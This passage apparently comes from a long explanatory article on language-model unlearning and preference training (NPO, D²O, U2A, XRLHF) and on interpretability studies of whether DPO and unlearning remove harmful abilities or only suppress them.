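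Some of the answers were also garbled, because the creators had tried to get varied answers by making Alpaca's choice of words unusually random. The 2024 version reduced garbled and unclear text by 32% and combined human labels with AI ones. Ji and colleagues trained the same model, based on Llama 2, on each dataset with a form of RLHF. The model trained on the older data gave a less harmful answer than the original model in 63.8% of comparisons, and the one trained on the newer data did so in 94.0%. With a different starting model, switching to the newer data raised the figure only from 83.7% to 86.5%. RLHF might therefore have done better in Yao and colleagues' experiment with cleaner data, though it is hard to predict by how much.

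### Positive examples in the unlearning method

Unlearning also used some good answers. Its normal data consisted of TruthfulQA questions paired with the test's best answers, about 570 pairs in ByteDance's code. The KL term kept the model's predictions on this text close to those of the original OPT-1.3B, so it preserved the model's existing behavior rather than teaching it to give these answers.

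Yao and colleagues warn that if the normal data looks too different from the forget set, a model may learn to recognize the format of a prompt instead of the harm in it. They therefore used questions and answers for both. But TruthfulQA also supplied the normal questions in the final test, so a model that answered only questions resembling TruthfulQA's would have passed. The model with random answers still left at least one of these questions blank, which asked who lives at 4 Privet Drive in real life. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause refusals on normal prompts.

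In a further test, the researchers replaced the random answers with the sentence "I can't assist it." The harmful rates were 1% and 3%, the same as for plain gradient ascent, and diversity was 0.864, about the same as for RLHF. By the paper's measures, this was the most successful version of unlearning, and the model now wrote the refusals itself.

That sentence is a positive example in the strong sense, because people wrote and approved it as a demonstration. In the three-answer example, pairing each gradient ascent step with an ordinary training step on the refusal raises the refusal's probability from 5% to 84% after three steps and to 99% after six. The blank answer, which previously took nearly all the probability, falls below 1%. The combined step has the same form as DPO's, but it uses one fixed preferred answer for every prompt and lacks the weighting that shrinks DPO's updates once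 the model ranks a pair correctly.

Yao and colleagues offer the fixed refusal as an option for developers who dislike nonsense, and add that a program could replace the nonsense afterward. Either way, the positive example takes almost no effort to produce, which weakens their main reason for not using one. But a single sentence doesn't suit every prompt. Their harmful prompts include requests for advice on passing a college final and on what to say at the end of a first date. A developer who wanted useful replies to those would need more positive examples, from people or from another model.

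## Later methods that join unlearning and preference training

Gradient ascent can keep lowering the probability of an answer long after the model has stopped giving it, and it doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Since 2024, researchers have borrowed from preference training to address both problems. Some of their methods still use only bad answers as human-labeled data, but the more successful ones get good answers from another source.

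### Dropping the preferred answer from DPO

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treat each item in a forget set as a comparison that has a rejected answer but no preferred one. DPO's loss is −ln σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)), where an answer's implied reward r̂ is β ln(π/π_ref). Without a preferred answer, the first reward disappears. Because −ln σ(−z) equals ln(1 + eᶻ), the rest simplifies. Zhang and colleagues also multiply it by 2/β, so that training starts with steps exactly as strong as those of gradient ascent. For an unwanted answer y, the loss of negative preference optimization (NPO) is:

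NPO loss = (2/β) · ln(1 + [π(y) / π_ref(y)]^β)

This is the loss DPO would have if every unwanted answer had a rival whose probability never changed. Training lowers it by making y less likely, but it can never fall below 0, whereas the loss in gradient ascent can fall forever. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making unlearning more stable. The effect on each training step is easier to see in the gradient:

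W · ∇ ln π(y), where W = 2π(y)^β / (π(y)^β + π_ref(y)^β)

Gradient ascent moves in the same direction but keeps W at 1. With β at 0.1, NPO's weight shrinks like this:

| Probability of the unwanted answer, relative to the reference model | W in gradient ascent | W in NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 times lower | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10¹⁰ times lower | 1 | 0.18 |
| 10²⁰ times lower | 1 | 0.02 |

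In the third row, the probability ratio raised to the power of 0.1 is 0.1, so the weight W is 2 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 0.18. A 100-token answer reaches this weight when each token becomes only about a fifth less likely. With a smaller β, the weight falls more slowly, and as β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove the effect in a much simpler model, a logistic regression whose training examples have little in common. Gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point by a distance proportional to the number of steps. With NPO, the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number, so training for too long does much less damage.

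NPO doesn't change where the lost probability goes, however. Take the earlier example of a model that can respond to a harmful prompt with harmful advice (80% at the start), a refusal (5%) or a blank (15%). Ten steps of size 1, with β at 1 for NPO, give these results:

| Method | Harmful advice | Refusal | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| NPO | 4% | 5% | 91% |

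The refusal's probability no longer falls almost to zero, but the blank still gains nearly all the probability that the harmful advice loses. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO, unlike DPO, doesn't require a developer to specify a replacement answer. This saves work, but it means the model's existing habits determine what it answers instead.

### Forgetting invented authors

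Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author, and a Llama 2 assistant was trained on all of them. Since the authors don't exist, the assistant could have learned about them only in this training. The researchers could therefore train a second model without the authors to be forgotten, as the target for unlearning. They used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model's results with the second model's, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This is a fairly lenient standard, because a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference.

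When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, some older methods also passed. At 5%, only NPO and its variants did. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. Gradient ascent failed at both 5% and 10%, although the researchers judged every method at its best point. In the 1% task, gradient ascent reached that point after six steps, and the model deteriorated drastically soon afterward. With more weight on the remaining authors, NPO passed even at 50% and 90%.

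The answers about the remaining authors are positive examples. They helped protect what the model should remember, and giving them more weight also improved the forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these examples preserve the form of a normal answer while NPO removes particular facts. The printed samples are consistent with this. When asked about a forgotten author, the model trained with both NPO and these examples wrote a fluent sentence with the wrong details, whereas models trained with gradient ascent tended to produce gibberish. Models trained to say "I don't know" about the forgotten authors often gave the same answer to common-knowledge questions.

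On TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget fictional authors, a fluent wrong answer is the right result because a model that had never heard of the author would also have to guess. The same kind of answer would be a bad result for someone asking which medicines are dangerous to take together. Negative preference optimization (NPO) can make a model forget without making its output incoherent, but it doesn't teach the model a good reply to a harmful or risky question, so a developer who wants one needs another method.

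### Using the model's own answers as the contrast

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, also derived NPO's loss, apart from its scaling, by dropping the preferred answer from DPO. They considered the result a failure because it gave the model no answer to learn to produce. But they didn't want to restore the human-preferred answers, since many were harmful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset from Yao and colleagues' comparison, both answers are unsafe in 47% of pairs, and only 37% of pairs have a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

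Their method, called D²O, keeps the answers that people labeled unsafe and contrasts them with answers written by the model itself. For each unsafe answer, training uses 11 of the model's own answers to the same prompt:

loss = −ln σ(β · average of ln [π(own answer) / π_ref(own answer)] − α ln [π(unsafe answer) / π_ref(unsafe answer)])

With α and β both at 0.1, this is DPO's loss with an average in place of the single preferred answer. If one of the 11 answers is harmful, the other ten dilute its effect.

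Duan and colleagues wrote 11 instructions asking for a reply without harmful, illegal or biased content, and had the model answer each of 14,016 prompts once under each instruction. This produced 154,176 answers, called "positive instances" in the paper's appendix. The researchers then left the instructions out during training so that the model would learn to answer this way without being asked.

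The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They started from a version of Alpaca-7B, which had also written answers for the dataset. In this table, lower harmfulness scores are better, and the win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original Alpaca's. Ties were common and don't count as wins.

| Training | Harmfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | – |
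| Gradient ascent on unsafe answers | 1.21 | 20.1% |
| Loss with unsafe answers only, as in NPO | −0.91 | 34.3% |
| Imitation of the instructed answers only | −1.44 | 40.7% |
| Unsafe answers against uninstructed ones | 1.09 | 21.8% |
| Unsafe answers against instructed ones (D²O) | −4.27 | 61.8% |
| DPO on the full set of human comparisons | −3.16 | 40.2% |

Each half of the data achieved little on its own compared with the combination. In the fifth row, where the model generated its own positive examples without the instructions, the method hardly improved on Alpaca and did worse than training with no contrasting answers. The generated answers were often harmful, so training partly reinforced the behavior it was supposed to remove. The method therefore depended on people's written instructions about what a good answer should avoid, even though no person had labeled a good answer.

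D²O also beat DPO on the full dataset, which contains far more human labels. This supports Duan and colleagues' view that human-preferred answers can do harm when many of them are unsafe. Some of the other comparisons are less convincing. Gradient ascent left Alpaca's scores almost unchanged, including on a test of general knowledge, so this run may have been too weak. The model that scored harmfulness had also been trained on the SafeRLHF data, although two human raters who judged 200 answers from each model agreed that D²O's were the least harmful.

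The unsafe labels may be noisy too. An automatic classifier flagged 46.7% of the answers that people had labeled unsafe, compared with 40.7% of the whole dataset. If both the classifier and the labels were reliable, the gap should be much larger. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study errors in the negative labels.

They also tried adding better positive examples. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, corrected its own answers, and GPT-4o helped select the good ones. The harmfulness score barely moved, from −15.13 to −15.35, but the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78. In this experiment, at least, the unsafe answers and the model's own careful ones were nearly enough to make the model harmless, and the better examples mainly made it more helpful.

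### U2A: choosing which bad answers to unlearn

NPO and D²O use every bad answer in the forget set, but Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* that unlearning some negative examples makes a model worse. They still accept Yao and colleagues' argument that negative examples are cheaper to collect than positive ones.

Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), begins with an estimate of how much unlearning one bad answer would change the average reward of the model's answers. Let J be that average, as scored by a reward model, and let ω be the weight on the bad answer. Suppose unlearning minimizes ω ln π(bad answer) plus the squared distance between the new and old parameters. The second part limits the change, and for a small ω the parameters move by about −(ω/2)∇ ln π(bad answer). The average reward then changes by:

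ΔJ ≈ −(ω/2) · ∇J · ∇ ln π(bad answer)

Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇J raises the reward, while moving them along the other gradient makes the bad answer more likely. Unlearning the bad answer therefore raises the reward if the two directions conflict and lowers it if they agree.

An invented model with two parameters shows how a bad answer can be worth keeping. Raising the first parameter makes answers clearer, and raising the second makes them more careful. Let ∇J be (2, 1), so that clarity matters more to the reward, and let ω be 0.1:

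| Bad answer | Gradient of its log-probability | Product with ∇J | Change in reward after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled and reckless | (−1, −1) | −3 | +0.15 |
| Clear but reckless | (1, −1) | 1 | −0.05 |

Unlearning the clear but reckless answer makes the model slightly more careful, but the model loses more in clarity than it gains in care, because gradient ascent on a whole answer lowers the probability of everything in it, including the good parts.

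Feng and colleagues randomly selected 150 groups of 32 bad answers and measured how a Llama 2 model's reward changed after it unlearned each group. Unlearning some groups raised the reward and unlearning others lowered it. The researchers then scored individual tokens with a reward model. On the SafeRLHF dataset, unlearning usually helped if more than about 60% of a group's tokens had below-average scores, and usually hurt if fewer did.

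The bad answers in these experiments were the rejected answers in preference pairs. This may explain some of the harm, because a rejected answer in UltraFeedback can still be quite good.

U2A uses the estimates to choose and weight examples. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the method looks for those that maximize:

J after unlearning − β · (√ω₁ + √ω₂ + … + √ωₙ)

The second term favors a short list of examples. If all the weight is on one example, the sum of the square roots is 1; if 100 examples share it equally, the sum is 10. Because trying every possible list would take far too long, the procedure builds one up:

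1. Estimate the gain from unlearning each bad answer, select the 1,000 to 2,000 with the highest estimates and give them equal weights.
2. Unlearn these answers with their current weights.
3. Estimate the gains again for the updated model and add the best of the remaining answers to the list.
4. Raise the weights of answers that contribute more to the reward and lower the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the objective improves by no more than 0.01 or the procedure has run for ten iterations.

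An exact estimate in step 3 would require the curvature of the loss for every pair of parameters, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Feng and colleagues replace the curvature with a constant, which leaves the product of two gradients, as in the formula above.

Most estimated gains were close to zero, and a small number of examples accounted for most of the improvement. When the researchers instead unlearned the same number of randomly chosen examples, the Llama 3 model's reward was consistently lower. Adding low-gain examples to a good selection had little effect on the reward and sometimes reduced it.

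### How U2A compares with PPO and DPO

U2A can choose examples for several unlearning losses. Gradient ascent worked best on UltraFeedback. The win rates here include a correction for answer length:

| Training | Llama 3 reward | Llama 3 win rate | Llama 2 reward | Llama 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning or preference training | −4.996 | 10.6% | −8.578 | 11.9% |
| Gradient ascent on all selected-for-removal answers | −4.760 | 13.1% | −8.283 | 11.7% |
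| Gradient ascent with U2A | 1.105 | 24.8% | −7.154 | 20.1% |
| PPO | −1.302 | 23.4% | −6.971 | 17.1% |
| DPO | −0.277 | 25.3% | −6.728 | 16.6% |

Choosing and weighting the examples made a large difference to gradient ascent on both models. U2A's results were mixed compared with those of PPO and DPO. It had the highest reward of the three on Llama 3 and the lowest on Llama 2, though it had the best win rate on Llama 2. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba, its reward of −2.273 was slightly better than PPO's −2.913 and DPO's −2.762.

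Some of the win rates are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. On Llama 3, DPO's win rate is 25.30% in the main results, about level with U2A's, but 29.30% in an appendix, which would put DPO clearly ahead. On Qwen, the paper gives U2A's win rate as both 14.97% and 13.97%, and DPO's 14.46% falls between them.

U2A also reduced fluency on Llama 3. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 9.4 with U2A, compared with 2.8 with plain gradient ascent. Lower values usually indicate more natural text, though repetition can also lower perplexity.

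On SafeRLHF, where the aim was to reduce harm, PPO and DPO did better overall. The rate of harmful answers in this table is one of four that the researchers measured:

| Training | Llama 3 reward | Llama 3 harmful answers | Llama 2 reward | Llama 2 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning or preference training | −19.827 | 84.8% | −20.361 | 83.7% |
| Gradient ascent on all selected-for-removal answers | −18.011 | 82.9% | −19.103 | 79.2% |
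| Gradient ascent with U2A | −7.609 | 16.2% | −15.993 | 11.2% |
| PPO | −8.640 | 3.1% | −8.172 | 0% |
| DPO | −7.160 | 0% | −8.143 | 0% |

Even with carefully chosen examples, unlearning left more than a tenth of answers harmful, while DPO left none by the same measure. This counts against the argument that unlearning is best suited to stopping harmful output. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn what to generate as well as what to avoid. They suggest that Llama 3 did better than Llama 2 because its broader pretraining helps it infer good behavior from bad examples alone. They also suggest that SafeRLHF's negative examples are noisier than UltraFeedback's. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

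When the researchers added positive examples to U2A, it improved further. The percentages are relative to the number of positive examples that PPO and DPO used:

| Positive examples added | Llama 3 reward | Llama 3 win rate | Qwen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.105 | 24.8% | −2.273 |
| 20% | 1.543 | 28.7% | −1.934 |
| 40% | 2.214 | 29.9% | −1.627 |
| 60% | 2.351 | 30.5% | −1.582 |

Most of the gain came from the first 40%, so a developer who can afford only a few good answers would do better to use them than to rely on bad answers alone.

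U2A clearly saves computing time only when compared with PPO. On UltraFeedback with Llama 3, one pass of training took 270 minutes with U2A, 156 with DPO and 1,136 with PPO, including training PPO's reward model. Feng and colleagues note that U2A processed 27,351 examples and DPO only 12,227, and estimate that DPO would need 349 minutes to process as many as U2A. But each DPO example is a pair of answers, so DPO's data contained about 24,500 answers, not many fewer than U2A's. U2A also needs a reward model, but its time doesn't include training one because it used an existing model.

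### Where U2A gets its positive information

That reward model qualifies the claim that U2A learns only from negative examples. Calculating ∇J requires information about which changes would improve the model's answers, and a list of bad answers can't provide it. The appendices describe two reward models. The analysis of individual examples used Beaver-7B-v3.0, from the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF, to measure how unlearning affected the reward, because that model can score every token. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B graded the finished models.

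Feng and colleagues don't separately name the reward model that guided the selection in the main experiments. Beaver seems more likely, given the reason for using it. If Skywork had both guided the selection and scored the results, U2A's high reward on Llama 3 would mean less. Either reward model had learned from comparisons, so the preferred answers in those comparisons influence which bad answers U2A unlearns and how strongly, even though the language model never trains on the preferred answers during unlearning.

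The models were also trained on positive examples before unlearning began. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of preferred and rejected answers, with rejected answers making up 65% of the mixture for SafeRLHF and 70% for UltraFeedback. They then tried to unlearn some of the rejected ones. Because each model had already learned to imitate thousands of better answers to similar prompts, the probability removed from rejected answers could shift to better ones.

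This setup may also have made unlearning easier. Meta had already trained the Llama models to be safe assistants, but after the fine-tuning they gave harmful answers to about 84% of the SafeRLHF test prompts. U2A was removing behavior that the researchers had just added, and part of its success may have come from restoring the models' earlier behavior. A developer working from user reports about a deployed model would face a different problem, since the faults could come from anywhere in its training.

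The results still support a narrower case for unlearning. A developer who already has a good reward model and a capable assistant can improve the assistant considerably without showing it any new good answers. The comparisons used to train the reward model cost money, but developers can reuse the same reward model across many projects.

### Unlearning misleading comparisons

Unlearning can also be used after RLHF to correct bad answers, not only as a replacement for it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model that still gives some bad answers after RLHF. Its method, XRLHF, looks for the human comparisons that led to a bad answer and unlearns them.

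In one of their examples, from Anthropic's helpfulness data, a user asks where to learn about selling on Amazon. The preferred answer says to "check out this page" without identifying the page, while the rejected answer names Amazon's Seller Central and suggests several forums. The researchers consider the label wrong. In other cases, a label may be right for its own prompt but cause the reward model to misjudge answers to another prompt.

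The method finds the responsible comparisons using the last layer of the reward model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Training on a comparison tends to give a high reward to the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' lists. A bad answer will also tend to receive a high reward if its list is close to some of these differences or equal to a weighted average of them.

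For example, if the weights are (2, 1), two comparisons with differences of (3, 1) and (1, 3) have rewards of 7 and 5. A bad answer with the list (2, 2) lies halfway between them, so its reward is their average, 6. The method would identify these two comparisons as the source of the bad answer's high score. With real data, the method sorts all comparisons by their distance from the bad answer and adds the nearest ones until some weighted average of them matches the answer. If no weighted average matches exactly, the method uses the closest one.

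The next step is to run the reward model's training backward on the chosen comparisons, which lowers the score of each preferred answer and raises that of each rejected answer. The language model then receives more reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model, but only on prompts where it had answered badly. On the other prompts, a KL penalty keeps it close to its previous behavior. Deleting the comparisons and repeating all of RLHF would take much more computation and would also remove anything useful the model had learned from those comparisons about other prompts.

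Liu and colleagues set aside 500 prompts, about 0.4% of the Anthropic data, and had the RLHF model answer them. Answers were marked unsatisfactory if a reward model scored them below a threshold based on human evaluation. On new prompts, OPT-1.3B, the small model from Yao and colleagues' experiment, beat the supervised model 68.0% of the time after PPO and 78.5% after the repair, with GPT-4 as the judge. In a summarization task with Llama 2, the gain was smaller, from 68.4% to 72.5%.

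These results suggest that the repair works, but they are weaker evidence that the method finds the causes of bad answers. The researchers check its explanations mainly by whether answers improve after unlearning, but some of that improvement could come from the extra reinforcement learning on prompts the model had answered badly. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the identified comparisons and see whether the bad answers disappear.

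The only new labels XRLHF needs are judgments of whether each of the 500 answers is satisfactory. A user's report could in principle supply such a label. This easy-to-collect negative example would then help a developer find answers that were wrongly marked as preferred.

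## What preference training changes inside a model: a toxicity experiment

Researchers usually judge preference training and unlearning by a model's answers. But a model that stops writing insults may still be able to write them, and they could reappear in a situation nobody tested. In their review of unlearning, Liu and colleagues describe its goal as eliminating the influence of chosen data and removing the capabilities that came with it, whereas RLHF and DPO aim only to make preferred answers more likely.

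### Finding the parts of GPT-2 that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the inside of GPT-2 medium, a model with about 355 million parameters, before and after DPO. For each token, this model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers, its internal state. Each of its 24 layers adds something to the state, and the final state determines the next token. Much of what a layer adds comes from 4,096 simple units called neurons. With x for the state, a neuron adds:

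f(k · x) · v

The key vector k determines which states activate the neuron, and the neuron then adds the value vector v. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative values.

The researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input. They trained it on about 560,000 online comments labeled for toxicity, and it correctly classified 94% of the comments held back for testing. The probe's weights define a direction, and the further a state lies in that direction, the higher the probe's toxicity score for the text. The researchers then picked the 128 of GPT-2's roughly 98,000 neurons whose value vectors pointed closest to that direction. They also calculated which words each vector makes more likely. One neuron promoted swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and another promoted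 "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

To test whether these vectors affect what the model writes, Lee and colleagues gave it 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text and subtracted one of the vectors from its final state as it wrote. Subtracting the swear-word neuron's vector lowered an automatic toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. These drops show that the directions affect the output, but not how much of the toxic text the swear-word neuron had caused, because the researchers chose how much to subtract.

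### What DPO changed and what it left alone

The researchers generated 24,576 preference pairs without asking people to compare answers. For each pair, GPT-2 continued a Wikipedia sentence twice. The preferred continuation was its ordinary output, which nobody had approved. For the rejected one, the researchers used the probe to steer GPT-2 toward toxic text. DPO needed only about 6,000 of these pairs.

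The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. After the word "Holy", the original model continued with a swear word, while the trained one wrote "cow, this is a great book!"

Lee and colleagues then compared the parameters using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Every part of the model scored above 0.99, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, but those neurons now activated less. An invented neuron with the key (2, −1) shows how this can happen. If the state is (1, 1), the product k · x is 2 − 1 = 1, and the neuron adds its toxic value vector. If earlier layers now produce the state (0.4, 1.2), the product is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the neuron adds almost nothing, even though its own parameters are the same as before.

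The change in the state came from tiny adjustments to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, which in GPT-2 means their activations were slightly below zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.1, moving its value vector by 0.01 in one direction moves the state by 0.001 in the opposite direction. A thousand such neurons together move it by 1. Consistent with this explanation, most value vectors had shifted in the direction opposite to the state's shift.

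Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. The fact that the parameters barely changed is weak evidence for this by itself, since those tiny changes more than halved the toxicity. But suppressed knowledge or behavior can sometimes be recovered, and the researchers restored the toxic behavior in their trained model, which would have been hard if the ability were gone.

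The researchers suspect that the KL penalty in DPO's objective kept the individual changes small. The choice of preferred continuations may also have contributed, since GPT-2 was already likely to write them and had little new to learn from them.

### The reply: toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this account. Their team includes Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study. They tested the role of toxic neurons with activation patching. In the original model, they set chosen neurons to the average activations those neurons have after DPO, left all the others alone and measured toxicity again. If DPO worked mainly by quieting toxic neurons, patching only those should reproduce most of its effect. The researchers used a different automatic score from Lee and colleagues, so the GPT-2 figures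 differ:

| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | After patching the 256 most toxic neurons | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. In each model, 52% to 58% of neurons came to push the state less toward toxicity, while the rest pushed it slightly more, but the first group outweighed the second. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that had shifted away from toxicity, the score fell below DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models. Because these were more than half of all the neurons, the result shows how widely DPO spreads its effect but reveals little about what any particular neuron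 does.

The two studies agree that the model's ability to produce toxic text remains after training. Yang and colleagues infer from the small, scattered changes that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". Both studies also measure toxicity along a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions for different kinds of toxic language in GPT-2, many neurons pushed toward one kind and away from another, so their division of neurons into toxic and anti-toxic may be too simple.

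### Other kinds of preference training

PPO and KTO might change a model differently from DPO. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three assistants of 3 to 4 billion parameters with each of these three methods and three others. They broke down the models' internal states before and after this training into features, which are recurring patterns of activity, and checked which features appeared in both. Most of the original features remained under every method.

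The methods did differ in how easily a probe could distinguish preferred from rejected answers using the model's internal state. This became easier after KTO. It became harder after DPO in the Llama and Qwen models, and hardly changed after PPO.

These results are little evidence of whether preference training can remove a harmful ability. The training data was UltraFeedback, whose creators had added no safety conversations, so the researchers weren't trying to remove one. Most of the methods also changed behavior very little. On a test of conversation, DPO raised the Llama model's average score only from 6.33 to 6.45 out of 10. The exception was ORPO, one of the other three methods, which cut the Llama model's score to 2.12 and the Qwen model's from 7.35 to 5.41. Sinha and colleagues also trained small add-on matrices instead of all the parameters, which may have helped preserve the original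 features.

### What would count as removal

For unlearning in its older sense, removing the influence of particular data, there is a clear standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it as a limit on a distance:

distance(unlearned model, model retrained without the forget set) ≤ τ

Here τ is the largest difference a developer will tolerate, and the distance can compare either parameters or behavior. A low score on questions about the forgotten data isn't enough to show that a model matches a retrained one. The retrained model might still answer some of those questions, because the same facts appear elsewhere or because it guesses well, so a model that refuses them all would differ from it.

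The standard also covers skills. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission. If the model no longer reproduces those solutions but is still better at mathematics because of them, their influence remains.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for attempts to meet this standard. Yao and colleagues' experiment on harmful answers would not qualify, because it aimed to change behavior. To make a model "forget" how to help build a bomb, someone has to decide whether to block only the instructions or also some of the chemistry, and they can't settle that by comparing the model with a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues accept that stopping the output is often all a developer needs. They also consider the terms "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" a reasonable compromise, provided researchers test each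 against its own goal.

The standard may be impossible to meet even for data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that efficient methods for adjusting a finished model cannot in general match retraining, because their results depend on the order of the model's earlier training stages.

It can also be hard to know which data to remove, even though negative examples may be easy to collect. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha (2026) considers a request to stop a model from reproducing a song or book when nobody knows which of its training documents contain the text. Forget sets built with ordinary search methods did not suppress the requested text selectively. A set built with knowledge of the test passages nearly eliminated it, but also suppressed much text that nobody had asked to remove.

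### Testing the tests

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked whether several tests for knowledge remaining inside a model work, using models where the right answer was known. He invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. Some models learned the cities of 108 people and then had to forget the cities of 48 of them. For comparison, he trained other models that never saw those 48. He also made models that had certainly only suppressed the facts. For these, he applied NPO, the method based on DPO's rejected answers, to the upper layers alone, so the lower layers could not change and still encoded the cities.

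The deliberately suppressed models gave the right city about as rarely as the never-taught ones, so their answers could not reveal the difference. Tests of the models' internal states could. The scores below, for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, give the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten person leaves a stronger trace in the model than in one that never learned the facts. A score of 0.5 means that the test finds no difference:

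| Test | Deliberately suppressed | NPO on the whole model | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe find the city in the last layer? | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| How likely is the city if the model answers from a middle layer? | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| How readily does the model learn the facts again? | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

RMU is an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal state in a random direction when it processes the material to be forgotten. Judging by the probe, NPO and RMU had both removed the facts almost completely. But the models relearned them more readily than a model that had never known them, which suggests that something remained. The evidence is strong for RMU but weaker for NPO, because with only 48 people, a score of 0.6 could arise by chance in a single run. Still, all five NPO models that Kaleem tested gave results in the same direction.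 The range for deliberately suppressed models in the last row also includes GPT-2.

The unlearned models also gave the right answer too low a probability, which is another sign of suppression. A model that was never taught about a person should not give their true birth city an especially low probability. After NPO, the Qwen models gave it a probability at least ten billion times lower than the never-taught model did. Some of this drop was general damage, because the birth cities of people whom no model had learned about also became less likely, but the probabilities of the cities the models were trained to forget fell much further.

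Larger models give similar results. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent with a KL term, much like Yao and colleagues' plain version, to the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B. In one setting, accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 71.0%, but the loss was largely reversible. Across their experiments, they found only one apparent case of lasting forgetting without wider damage. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) likewise found that most of 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers left the information in place.

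Experiments with invented facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) found that existing methods left most of the information in the models they tested. They also report signs that facts taught in a short extra round of training are easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. The facts about Kaleem's invented people and TOFU's invented authors are both of the easier kind.

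The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that unlearning can make models substantially safer by suppressing specific abilities, such as those related to biological threats, though this also prevents some legitimate uses.

### From small models to current ones

These experiments show that preference training can leave an ability in place, and that common unlearning methods often do too. They can't show how much of an ability remains in a leading assistant in 2026, which is far larger and has gone through many more kinds of training. Swearing is also a simple behavior that depends heavily on single words. Helping someone plan a crime takes both knowledge and reasoning, which training might affect differently.

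Results vary among small models. Toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and 3% in Llama. Mistral is nearly as large as Llama, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) reports that style-related features were central to preference training in a small model, but that only about 15% to 20% of the measured activity passed through those features in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

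Outside researchers can examine the internal states of large open models but not closed ones, and even for open models they usually have no retrained model for comparison. Current assistants also use more than their own parameters. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) survey systems with memory, search and other tools, and conclude that tests of the model alone cannot show that information has been removed from the whole system. For example, an assistant whose model no longer stores someone's address could still find it in notes from an earlier conversation.
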